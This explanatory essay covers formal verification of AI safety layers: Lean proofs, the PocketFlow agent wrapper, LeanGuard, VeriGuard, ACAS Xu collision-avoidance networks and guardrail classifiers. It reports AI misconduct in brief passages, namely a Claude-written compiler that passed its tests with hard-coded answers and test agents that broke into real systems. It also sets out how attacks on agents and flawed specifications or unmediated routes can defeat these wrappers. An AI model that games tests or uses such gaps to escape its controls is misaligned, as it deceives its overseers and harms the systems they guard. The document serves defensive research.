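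The July bug shows that a proof checker, like a test, can have loopholes. In February de Moura had written that "a proof cannot be gamed". He was contrasting proofs with tests, and his example was a C compiler written by Claude that passed its tests because it contained fixed answers. The *Lean Language Reference* recommends extra precautions for proofs that may be designed to mislead, as opposed to honest attempts that may contain mistakes. A developer who has trained or instructed an AI system to get proofs past the checker would be wise to take those precautions, even if nobody intends to deceive.

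### Cheaper proofs and the choice of what to prove

Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for most programmers. The seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) compares those figures with a small experiment from July. The blogger wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and asked language models to prove that one function always builds a correct decoding table. Several models could do it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the allowance on a 20-dollar monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite part of the function to make the proof easier. The blogger warns that the effort may grow steeply in larger systems.

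Some evidence comes from a larger project, in which Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify the component of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. According to Lean's June slides, the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That would make it about four or five times faster, although nobody did the same work without AI for comparison. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but a person still had to supply new proof strategies.

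Savings of this size could make proof practical for many rule-based wrappers. The programmer still has to decide what to prove, which is unusually easy for compression because decompressing a file should return the original data. For harder cases, de Moura suggests writing a slow but obviously correct program to serve as the specification, and having an AI prove that a faster one is equivalent. This would work for a limit on payments but not for "refuse fraudulent transfers", which requires judgement. De Moura notes that the specification of an AI safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic", and that someone has to decide what "correct" means.

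An AI system can also draft the specification, but then a person needs to read it closely. Claude chose the one-gigabyte limit in lean-zip's theorem because it was enough to complete the proof. The limit was visible and did no harm. In a theorem about a safety layer, a similar condition might exclude every message above a certain length. The kernel would still accept the proof, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem as written.

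## PocketFlow, a proved wrapper around an untrusted model

Lean-zip's theorem covers a program that runs on its own, but a safety layer runs alongside a learned model whose next output nobody can predict, so a useful proof about the layer has to hold whatever the model does. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) constructed such a proof for PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines that lets a language model use tools and files. They believe it is the first such proof for an agent framework.

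Developers using PocketFlow describe an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a task, such as reading a document, and labelled arrows lead from one task to the next. A task ends by naming an action, and PocketFlow follows the arrow with that label. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for an agent with four kinds of action. Their policy has three rules: the agent may read only files in its workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

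### A model that may do anything

An inspector who knows nothing about the agent could still show that the ten-line bank wrapper never sends more than 500 dollars at once. Moon and Varshney use a machine to check a similar argument. They wrote their version of the loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and represented the language model as a function with no body. The proof can rely only on the type of result the function returns, which is an action of one of the four kinds with its details, such as a file path, so it must cover every possible action. Verification engineers call this technique "havoc".

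The guarantee therefore does not depend on the model's training or capability. A more capable model still chooses its actions from the same set, and the proof covers every action in that set, in any order. The proof also covers a model that an attacker has taken over. Moon and Varshney compare the wrapper to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall into place by gravity when active control is lost.

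The proof compares two descriptions of the wrapper. The abstract model briefly describes what a safe wrapper may do, and the concrete model describes in detail how the loop works. In both, the wrapper starts each step in a state s, receives an action a from the language model, emits an event e and ends in a new state s′. An event is an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file. When the wrapper refuses an action, it emits a "no-effect" event. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must meet. For example, if e is a file read, the file must be in the workspace.

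Three conditions connect the two models:

1. They start in matching states.
2. Whenever the models are in matching states and the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step on the same action that emits a matching event and ends in a matching state.
3. For every such pair of steps, if the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

If all three hold, the concrete model refines the abstract one. The theorem also requires a separate proof that the abstract model obeys its policy at every step, for every sequence of actions. Given both, the concrete model obeys its own policy at every step, whatever language model supplies the actions.

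The argument covers any language model and any run of the concrete wrapper. The first condition gives the abstract model a matching starting point. The second gives it a match for each step in turn, which builds an abstract run with exactly the same actions. Every step of that run is safe, because the abstract model is safe for all sequences of actions. The third condition then guarantees that each concrete step is safe too. This is again induction, over the steps of a run instead of the letters of a text.

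### Two requests for a file

Suppose the workspace is `/agent/work/` and the language model outputs a request to read `/agent/work/invoice.txt`. The loop checks that the path is in the workspace, emits an event for the read and adds the path to its list of files read. The abstract model may read any file in the workspace, so it can take a matching step, after which its list and the loop's list both contain the invoice. The abstract step obeys the policy, so by the third condition the concrete step does too.

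Now suppose a deceptive email causes the untrusted model to request `/agent/bank/password.txt`. The check fails, so the loop emits a no-effect event and does not add the path to its list. The abstract model also has a refusal step that leaves its list unchanged, so the two states still match. The policy holds because the wrapper has not read the file.

If the programmer had forgotten the check, the loop would emit an event for reading the password file. The abstract model has no step that matches this event, so the second condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

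The finished theorem covers three records that the wrapper keeps. After any sequence of actions, every path on the list of reads starts with the workspace's path, every tool on the list of calls is an approved one, and the step count is within its limit. The condition "starts with" needs as much scrutiny as the one-gigabyte limit in lean-zip's theorem. If the comparison is purely textual, as the function name `StartsWith` suggests, a developer who entered the workspace as `/agent/work`, without the final slash, would also allow reads from `/agent/workshop`, which is outside the workspace, and the proof would still be valid.

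### What the proof assumes

The theorem is about events in a mathematical model. To apply it to real files and money, Moon and Varshney need an assumption they call effect exclusivity, namely that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the checked interface and has an event in the mathematical model. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation, and the route gap appears here. If the agent can call Python directly or has its own network connection, the theorem does not cover what it does that way.

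The trusted computing base of the finished system contains:

- the concrete policy, meaning the rules themselves
- the definitions of which states and events match
- the assumption that every external effect passes through the interface
- the code that turns the language model's text into an action and hands it to the loop
- Dafny's proof tool, and its compiler, which produces the Python program that runs.

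The language model, its prompts and its training are not on the list. The code that interprets the model's text only has to deliver some valid action. If it misreads a request, the wrapper still checks the result, so the mistake can replace one permitted action with another but can't get a forbidden one through.

The proof does not cover the Python interpreter, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, which is software that confines a whole program and limits the damage if one of these layers fails. Sandboxes have faults too, and engineers generally check them by audit rather than by proof. A Linux flaw that let a program gain privileges it should not have had existed for almost ten years before it was disclosed in April 2026.

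A developer who installs the original PocketFlow does not get the guarantee, which applies only to the Python that Dafny generates from the verified loop. Even for the generated program, Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem is about the concrete model, not the running Python, and that the model leaves out timing and tasks that run at the same time. They tested the generated program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence, but it shows that nothing else happened only if the record included everything the agent did.

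### Checks for empty specifications

Amazon's engineers had a check that any program would pass, because it applied only under an impossible condition. The same could easily happen with PocketFlow, because Claude models wrote most of the specification, the models of the wrapper and the proof. Moon and Varshney took two kinds of precaution against this.

The first was to withhold the code from the step that writes the safety property. That step receives only the interface and a fixed template of properties, because a language model given the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code does, including its faults. A later step receives the code but cannot change the property.

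Each specification also has to pass three automatic checks, called gates. The resolution gate checks that Dafny can read the files and that the types fit together, with a 30-second limit. The vacuity gate empties the proof and checks that Dafny now rejects it, since a specification that an empty proof can satisfy imposes no requirement. For the discrimination gate, a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny has to reject that version too.

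Moon and Varshney tried this on two agents, with and without the restriction on what the specification writer could see. All the specifications passed all three gates, although one was partly empty. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph.

It belonged to an agent that looks up documents from an approved list. The template had no place for documents, only for files and tools. When the language model was not given the code, it recorded each document as a tool, which produced a meaningful rule with a misleading name. When it was given the code, it distinguished documents from tools and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool on the list must be approved was then true because the list was empty, and no rule governed the documents.

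The gates didn't detect this because they test the central part of the proof, not whether each safety rule applies to anything. Moon and Varshney call the gates necessary but not sufficient, and propose also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one state the agent can reach. For now, someone has to read the specification and work out what would cause an action to be refused under each rule.

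### How much of a policy fits into rules

Even a complete specification covers only actions, their details and the state of the system. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, which depend on the meaning of what a model writes. How much a specification leaves out depends on the agent's job.

Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements: 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant, 42 of 51 for the airline assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical records assistant. The rest concerned matters such as tone, making up facts, following a procedure in the right order, or common sense. Some of the enforceable rules also require expert knowledge. The researchers did not implement ten of the medical rules because they did not know enough medicine, for instance to list the right dosage units for each drug.

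The overall share of about three quarters applies only to policies that somebody has already written down precisely, and such policies are rare. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no policy and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without saying what that meant. Only five had general rules that someone could check, all for agents with a fixed job, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had any.

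The researchers had planned to write rules for the other benchmarks themselves, based on which answers each one marked as correct, but those answers often conflicted. In one benchmark for customer records, the correct response to a question about a sales lead was to refuse on privacy grounds, while the correct response to an almost identical question was to answer it. The researchers could not write a rule that fit both without changing the benchmark. A company that tries to turn its unwritten expectations into code may find that they conflict too.

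In these tests, strict rules did not stop agents from finishing legitimate work. With the checks in place, the in-car assistant completed 72 percent of its tasks at the first attempt, up from 59 percent, and the airline and medical assistants did at least as well as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason lets the agent try again in a permitted way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes a much worse result from another study. A guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The survey gives most of the field's main findings its lowest rating for certainty, so the effect of such checks on task completion probably has to be measured separately for each agent.

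### LeanGuard

PocketFlow's three rules are simple, but real policies often depend on what has already happened. For example, a policy may let an agent change an order only after the customer has confirmed the change. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a rule-based wrapper in Lean for policies like this.

LeanGuard intercepts each tool call before it runs. It takes the relevant facts from the company's database and its own log of earlier events, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. In the airline wrapper built by Hong and colleagues, however, the agent supplies the customer's identifier when it cancels a ticket, and the wrapper checks that the identifier matches the ticket. Unless another rule ties the identifier to the person who logged in, an agent that supplies another customer's identifier could cancel that customer's flight.

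A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The wrapper allows a call only if

(at least one permit applies) and (every relevant requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error).

If a fact is missing, the check ends in an error and the wrapper refuses the call. Rules can also refer to the past, such as requiring that an event has occurred at least once or that a condition has held continuously since some event. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that, for every policy and every history, the program's decision agrees with an independent mathematical definition of what the policy means. An inspector can therefore learn what LeanGuard will allow by reading the policy, without reading the program that applies it.

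The tests covered five small language models, each on 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the wrapper, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it they carried out none, which follows from the design, since the wrapper runs only the calls it allows. Agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the wrapper, 70.9 percent when it explained its refusals, and 68.9 percent when it did not. The drop from 72.7 to 70.9 percent could be due to chance, but the drop from 72.7 to 68.9 percent probably was not.

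The researchers estimated how often the agents broke the original English policy by having the largest of the five models judge the transcripts, including its own. It flagged 9.7 percent of runs without the wrapper and 6.5 percent with the wrapper and its explanations. LeanGuard had allowed every call in the flagged runs that used the wrapper. In some of these, the judge was wrong because it lacked facts that LeanGuard had taken from the database. In others, the English policy contained a rule missing from the Lean policy, such as a limit on the total mobile data a customer could add.

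On a second benchmark, in which attackers try to manipulate the agent, direct attacks succeeded 57.9 percent of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9 percent with it. However, the agents had permission only to read records, so honest tasks that required a change also failed, and the success rate on honest tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The telecoms results were better because honest tasks there rarely require changes. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, and honest tasks still succeeded about 75 percent of the time.

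A total of 289 attacks still succeeded with LeanGuard in place. LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything in any of them, and in 158 it allowed no call at all. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong diagnosis or a false statement of company policy, and no check on tool calls can prevent that.

### VeriGuard and the return of the learned model

Someone has to turn the English policy into rules. For LeanGuard, a language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's policies and people corrected them by hand. The result was 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean for 43 tools. Sankar and colleagues say their proofs do not catch mistakes in translating the policy into rules.

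*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) automates much more of the process. An administrator describes a security rule in English. A language model then writes a Python function that allows or refuses an action, along with formal conditions on the function's inputs and result. The system asks the administrator about ambiguities, or settles them itself if nobody is available, and then tests the function. A proof tool called Nagini then tries to prove that whenever the inputs meet their conditions, the result will meet its conditions too. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work.

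A learned model writes both the program and the standard that the program has to meet. If it misunderstands "staff may see only their own patients" in the same way both times, the proof will succeed and the wrapper will enforce the wrong rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is useful only if a person has checked that the conditions match what the administrator meant. Evidence from Dantas and colleagues suggests that this check matters. On one benchmark, language models that translated English into a formal language for planning problems got the meaning right only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the time. Planning problems are not security rules and newer models may do better, but a translation can still have the wrong meaning even when the code is valid.

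VeriGuard's wrapper also relies on a learned model each time it runs. The proved function needs definite inputs, such as a recipient or an amount, but the agent's plans are often in ordinary prose, so VeriGuard uses a language model to read them and fill in the inputs. This moves the judgement gap from the rule to the inputs. If the bank wrapper worked like this, it would still refuse any amount above 500. But if the language model read a request for 5,000 dollars as one for 500, the check would pass, and 5,000 dollars might leave the account, depending on how the payment system got its instructions.

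VeriGuard's results show how little a benchmark may reveal about the value of a proof. On a test with four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate to zero, from between 50 and 64 percent depending on the language model. But Miculicich and colleagues also tested a simpler guard, in which a language model read the policy and judged each action, and it reduced attack success to zero too. Agents finished more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guard, for example 63.3 percent against 40.2 percent with one model. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof.

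On another benchmark, whose rules forbid certain users from doing certain things on the web, 95 to 97 percent of VeriGuard's verdicts were correct. Most errors were refusals of permitted actions, but with two of the three language models, VeriGuard also missed about 1 percent of the violations. All of these errors can occur even if the function is proved to meet its conditions, because the conditions or the inputs may be wrong.

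### Routes around the wrapper

PocketFlow's and LeanGuard's proofs both assume that every action that matters passes through the wrapper. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to check the scripts and instructions that developers give to agents. It makes the same assumption, because it relies on the system to intercept every tool call the model makes.

In 2026, AI agents being tested reached real systems that their developers had meant to isolate them from. That July, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu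 Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In these incidents, the isolation failed because it was misconfigured or left open routes that nobody had foreseen.

The theorem about PocketFlow is consistent with these incidents because it applies only when an agent has no route around the wrapper. But the incidents show that this assumption can fail at two of the companies with the most experience running such agents, and a proof about the wrapper would not have closed those routes.

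Overlooked routes around the wrapper also weaken Moon and Varshney's argument that the match between the formal model and the real system is a matter of ordinary engineering, which does not get weaker as AI models become more capable. Whether such a route exists doesn't depend on which agent is running, but a strong agent may find and use one that a weak agent might never find, so the same oversight becomes more dangerous as agents improve. The guarantee is independent of the model's capability only for actions that go through the wrapper.

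The best defence is to give the agent few capabilities. Moon and Varshney point out that if an approved tool can run any command, the guarantee is only as good as that tool. The theorem would still show that the agent used only approved tools, even if it had used one of them to delete the company's files. LeanGuard refuses such tools. In its tests, it blocked 2,728 general commands because it could not determine what they would do.

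A household's bill-paying agent can work under that restriction, since it needs only one function for payments and some way of receiving invoices. An agent in a hacking test cannot, because it needs a command line and other computers to attack. Its developers have to rely mainly on the sandbox and the network around it, which are much larger than PocketFlow's loop and which nobody has proved correct.

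## ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network small enough to verify

The proof about PocketFlow covers any language model because it allows the model to request anything. That approach doesn't help when the safety layer is itself a learned model, because the proof must then be about the model's weights. Researchers have been writing such proofs since 2017 for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks are tiny, their inputs are physical measurements, and an older version of the system supplies the correct answers. Because those answers are known, Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for working out how to certify a learned system.

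### A table replaced by 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu first calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a lookup table for the computer to use in flight. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 of these networks, which together need less than three megabytes.

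A situation consists of seven values: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The designers rounded the time to one of nine values and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advice, so each network takes only the other five values as inputs. Each network returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

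Each network has 300 units, arranged in six layers between the inputs and the scores. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. The weights and constants are called parameters, and each network has about 13,000 of them.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for a network, because it gives advice for every possible combination of distances, angles and speeds, and may be wrong for combinations that no simulation covered.

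### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that searches for an input that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. They checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
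| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
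| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 83 |
| 7. If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |

The completed searches took about ten days of computing time. Katz and colleagues later decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep telling an aircraft to turn even when the intruder is far away. This may well be harmless, but a requirement that engineers drop after a network fails it provides less assurance than one they justified beforehand. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had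 already revealed the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, so they would have to repeat all the proofs about that network.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the advice. For one of the five inputs they checked, they proved that the advice stayed the same as long as no input value changed by more than 0.025, but found a change of at most 0.05 that altered it. Researchers often check local robustness because they can state it without specifying the right answer. A proof of robustness therefore does not show that the advice is correct, and if the network gives the wrong advice for the chosen input, it gives the same wrong advice for all the nearby inputs the proof covers.

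### Verifying a network with two units

A much smaller network is enough to show how verification works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method works out the range of each number in turn. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the claim, even though the claim is true, because the method adds two maximums that can't occur together. Whenever one unit outputs 1, the other outputs 0.

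Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

1. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is x₁ − x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 0. So y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
2. If x₂ is larger, then y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so y is never more than 1.

The same method works for larger networks. Each unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once a tool assumes which of the two each unit does, the network reduces to a set of linear formulas, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input breaks the property. But every additional unit doubles the number of combinations. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network of this kind, and most computer scientists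 doubt that there is one.

In practice, tools can avoid most of the combinations. Reluplex lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, tries to repair the inconsistency, and splits only on units it has repaired five times. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units. If a unit's sum can then only be positive, or only negative, the tool doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. Checking Property 1 still took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks.

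Newer tools also calculate better bounds. In the small network, call the difference z = x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. Likewise, ReLU(−z) never exceeds (−z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The lines preserve the fact that both units depend on the same difference, so the z cancels out, which proves the claim without any splitting. When the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into parts, calculates new bounds for each, and discards the parts where the new bounds prove the property. This method is called branch and bound, and graphics processors can work on many parts at once.

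### The 2025 competition

Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools performed on 25 sets of problems. The ACAS Xu set had 186 queries, each a property to check on one network within 116 seconds. Three tools answered all of them, including the five that Reluplex had left unanswered. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since one of the three tools, nnenum, ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors.

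The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 129 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 |
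| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN did not settle 124 of 2,699 queries. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every query about VGG-16 but failed on three in eight queries about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The VGG-16 queries were about changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who set the transformer queries had removed the easy ones.

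Language models are also transformers, but much larger ones. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition, whose designers kept them small because transformers are so hard to verify. Even a tool that could handle a network of GPT-3's size would need a property to prove, and "harmful", like "fraudulent", can't be translated into numerical ranges the way "the intruder is directly ahead" can be translated into a range of angles and distances.

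Some of the tools gave wrong answers. The organisers scored the competition under two rules. Under the strict rule, an input counted as breaking a property only if it did so exactly on the organisers' own machine. The tolerant rule allowed a margin of one millionth. SobolBox had 55 wrong or unsupported answers under the strict rule and 437 under the tolerant one. It tests sampled inputs, so its developer does not claim that a property holds for certain when the tool reports that it does. But tools designed to give proofs also made mistakes. NeuralSAT had 5 wrong or unsupported answers under the strict rule and 17 under the tolerant one, and CORA had 2 and 20. In one set of 50 queries, every property was false by design, but NeuralSAT reported that 12 held and CORA reported that 18 did. The winner made no errors under either rule, though its own team had designed that set.

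Users can check a reported violation by running the network, but if a tool reports no violations, they have to trust it. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a longer-term goal for the competition is to require tools to produce proofs that a small checker like Lean's kernel could verify.

### Rounded arithmetic

A verifier usually proves a theorem about a network that calculates exactly, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives some simple examples. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Double precision has more digits and gives the correct answer, 1. The order of the steps can also change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors that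 do many additions at once may combine the numbers in a different order each time, so the same machine may give different results for the same calculation.

The build gap also appears in a network's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be right about a network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong about the same network as it runs on a computer. They also built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular kinds of computer, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

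An honest developer's network contains no such trap. Rounding normally changes its scores only slightly, which matters when two pieces of advice have almost the same score. Kaulen and colleagues did find inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier competitions.

Verifying the network in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this unless the aircraft's computer uses it too. If engineers can calculate the largest possible rounding error, they can prove the property with enough margin to absorb it. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a promising way to do this. They argue that covering everything the installed network might do takes much more computation with floating-point arithmetic, which most networks use.

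Another weakness of the 2017 proofs is that Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, because exact calculation would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the errors small, but they acknowledge that the checks do not guarantee correct results.

### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

According to Pagetti (2023), the purpose of ACAS Xu is to keep an intruder out of the aircraft's "envelope", the protected space around it. None of the ten properties requires this. Each covers a single piece of advice at one moment, while an encounter involves a series of them. With an intruder directly ahead, a network could alternate between "strong left" and "strong right" every second and still satisfy properties 3 and 4, which rule out only "clear of conflict". The aircraft would then fly more or less straight at the intruder.

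A proof about a whole encounter has to include the movement of both aircraft. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and works out all the advice the network might give anywhere in that set. It then calculates everywhere the two aircraft could be a second later, and repeats. Each step has to overestimate slightly to avoid missing any possibility, and the overestimates build up, so the set may eventually include collisions that could never happen. The proof also needs assumptions about how sharply the intruder can turn, how accurate the sensors are and how quickly the aircraft follows the advice.

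Katz and colleagues left this work for the future. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CORA can now produce such proofs, for example that a network keeps a car at a safe distance for a limited time.

### Keeping part of the table

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, do not think the ten properties are enough to certify ACAS Xu, because they have no explicit link to the official standard for collision avoidance. The lookup table is part of that standard, so they use the table as the specification. Their system keeps a small part of the table on board and uses it wherever the network might disagree:

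1. They train a network to match the table as closely as possible.
2. They divide all possible situations into boxes, using the values in the table as boundaries.
3. For each box, they try to prove that any advice the network gives inside it is advice that the table gives for that box. If the table has "weak left" at some corners and "strong left" at others, the network may give either, but not "clear of conflict".
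4. They store a list of the boxes where the proof failed, along with the table's advice for them.
5. In flight, a checking program finds the box for the current situation. If the box is on the list, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

A fast, approximate tool dealt with many of the 304,000 boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact tools needed two to three days for the rest. To judge from the storage required, the proof failed for about 40,000 boxes with the 2017 networks but for fewer than 200 with the networks that Damour and colleagues had trained for the purpose. The list of failed boxes took up about four kilobytes, compared with four gigabytes, by their count, for the full table. So most of the difficulty of verifying a network may come from how its developers trained it.

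These results cover only encounters in which both aircraft are at the same height and fly at fixed speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second. Including all speeds would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. At the same rate, the exact tools would need at least eight months on similar hardware. The researchers justify the fixed speeds by saying they are usually the worst case, which leaves some situations uncovered.

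The guarantee also depends on the table. Where the proof succeeds, the system gives advice that the table would give in that situation or one very close to it. If the table's advice leads to a collision, the system's advice will too. Damour and colleagues rely on the authorities' acceptance of the table. They also compared their system with the table in simulated flights, in case matching the table box by box was not enough.

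### What the fallback has to guarantee

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A complicated component normally controls the system, while a simpler monitor checks it and switches to a trusted fallback when necessary. The monitor designed by Damour and colleagues relies on a list of situations in which the network might be wrong, so the network has to be small enough to verify.

Shielding, another form of runtime assurance, works with a network of any size. A shield checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that could lead to danger with a safe one. PocketFlow's wrapper does something similar when it refuses a request. Refusal is a good fallback for a bank account because the money stays where it is. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and without advice it keeps flying towards the intruder, so its fallback has to be an action that someone has shown to be safe.

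Let R be a set of situations from which the fallback can still keep the two aircraft apart. The shield works if three conditions hold:

1. The encounter starts in R, and no situation in R is a collision.
2. From any situation in R, the fallback's next action leads only to situations in R, whatever the intruder does within stated limits.
3. The shield allows an action by the network only if every situation it could lead to is in R. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

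By induction, the aircraft never leaves R, whatever the network advises.

The second condition means that the shield has to act early. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at the speeds above, closing 852 feet every second. If the fallback needs 20 seconds to turn away and the shield checks once a second, the fallback may have to take over while the aircraft are still 852 × 21 = 17,892 feet apart, which is more than three miles. A shield that waited until they were 10,000 feet apart would detect the danger, but too late. However, acting early means the shield will sometimes order unnecessary turns, and one of the aims of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, is to minimise unnecessary alerts.

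The proof also assumes that the shield's inputs match the true situation. If the network, the shield and the fallback all use the same faulty distance sensor, the shield may allow an action that leads to a collision. An independent sensor for the shield would reduce this risk.

To build R, engineers need a model of what each action can lead to. For aircraft, they can use the physics of flight and limits on how fast an intruder can fly and turn. They have no comparable model of what people will do after reading a chatbot's answer. A chatbot's safety layer can always refuse to answer, but it first has to determine whether the answer is harmful.

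## Guardrail classifiers, where the safety layer is itself learned

Many chatbots leave that decision to a guardrail classifier, which gives each message a score between 0 and 1. The code around the model can be very short. This invented example blocks any message that scores above 0.5:

```python
model = load("weights.bin")
THRESHOLD = 0.5

def allow(text):
    x = model.represent(text)
    z = dot(model.w, x) + model.b
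    score = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))
    return score <= THRESHOLD
```

Line five turns the message into a list of numbers called its representation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. Line six multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. Line seven applies the sigmoid function, which converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of zero becomes 0.5, and a larger total always gives a higher score. Lines six and seven are called the classifier's head.

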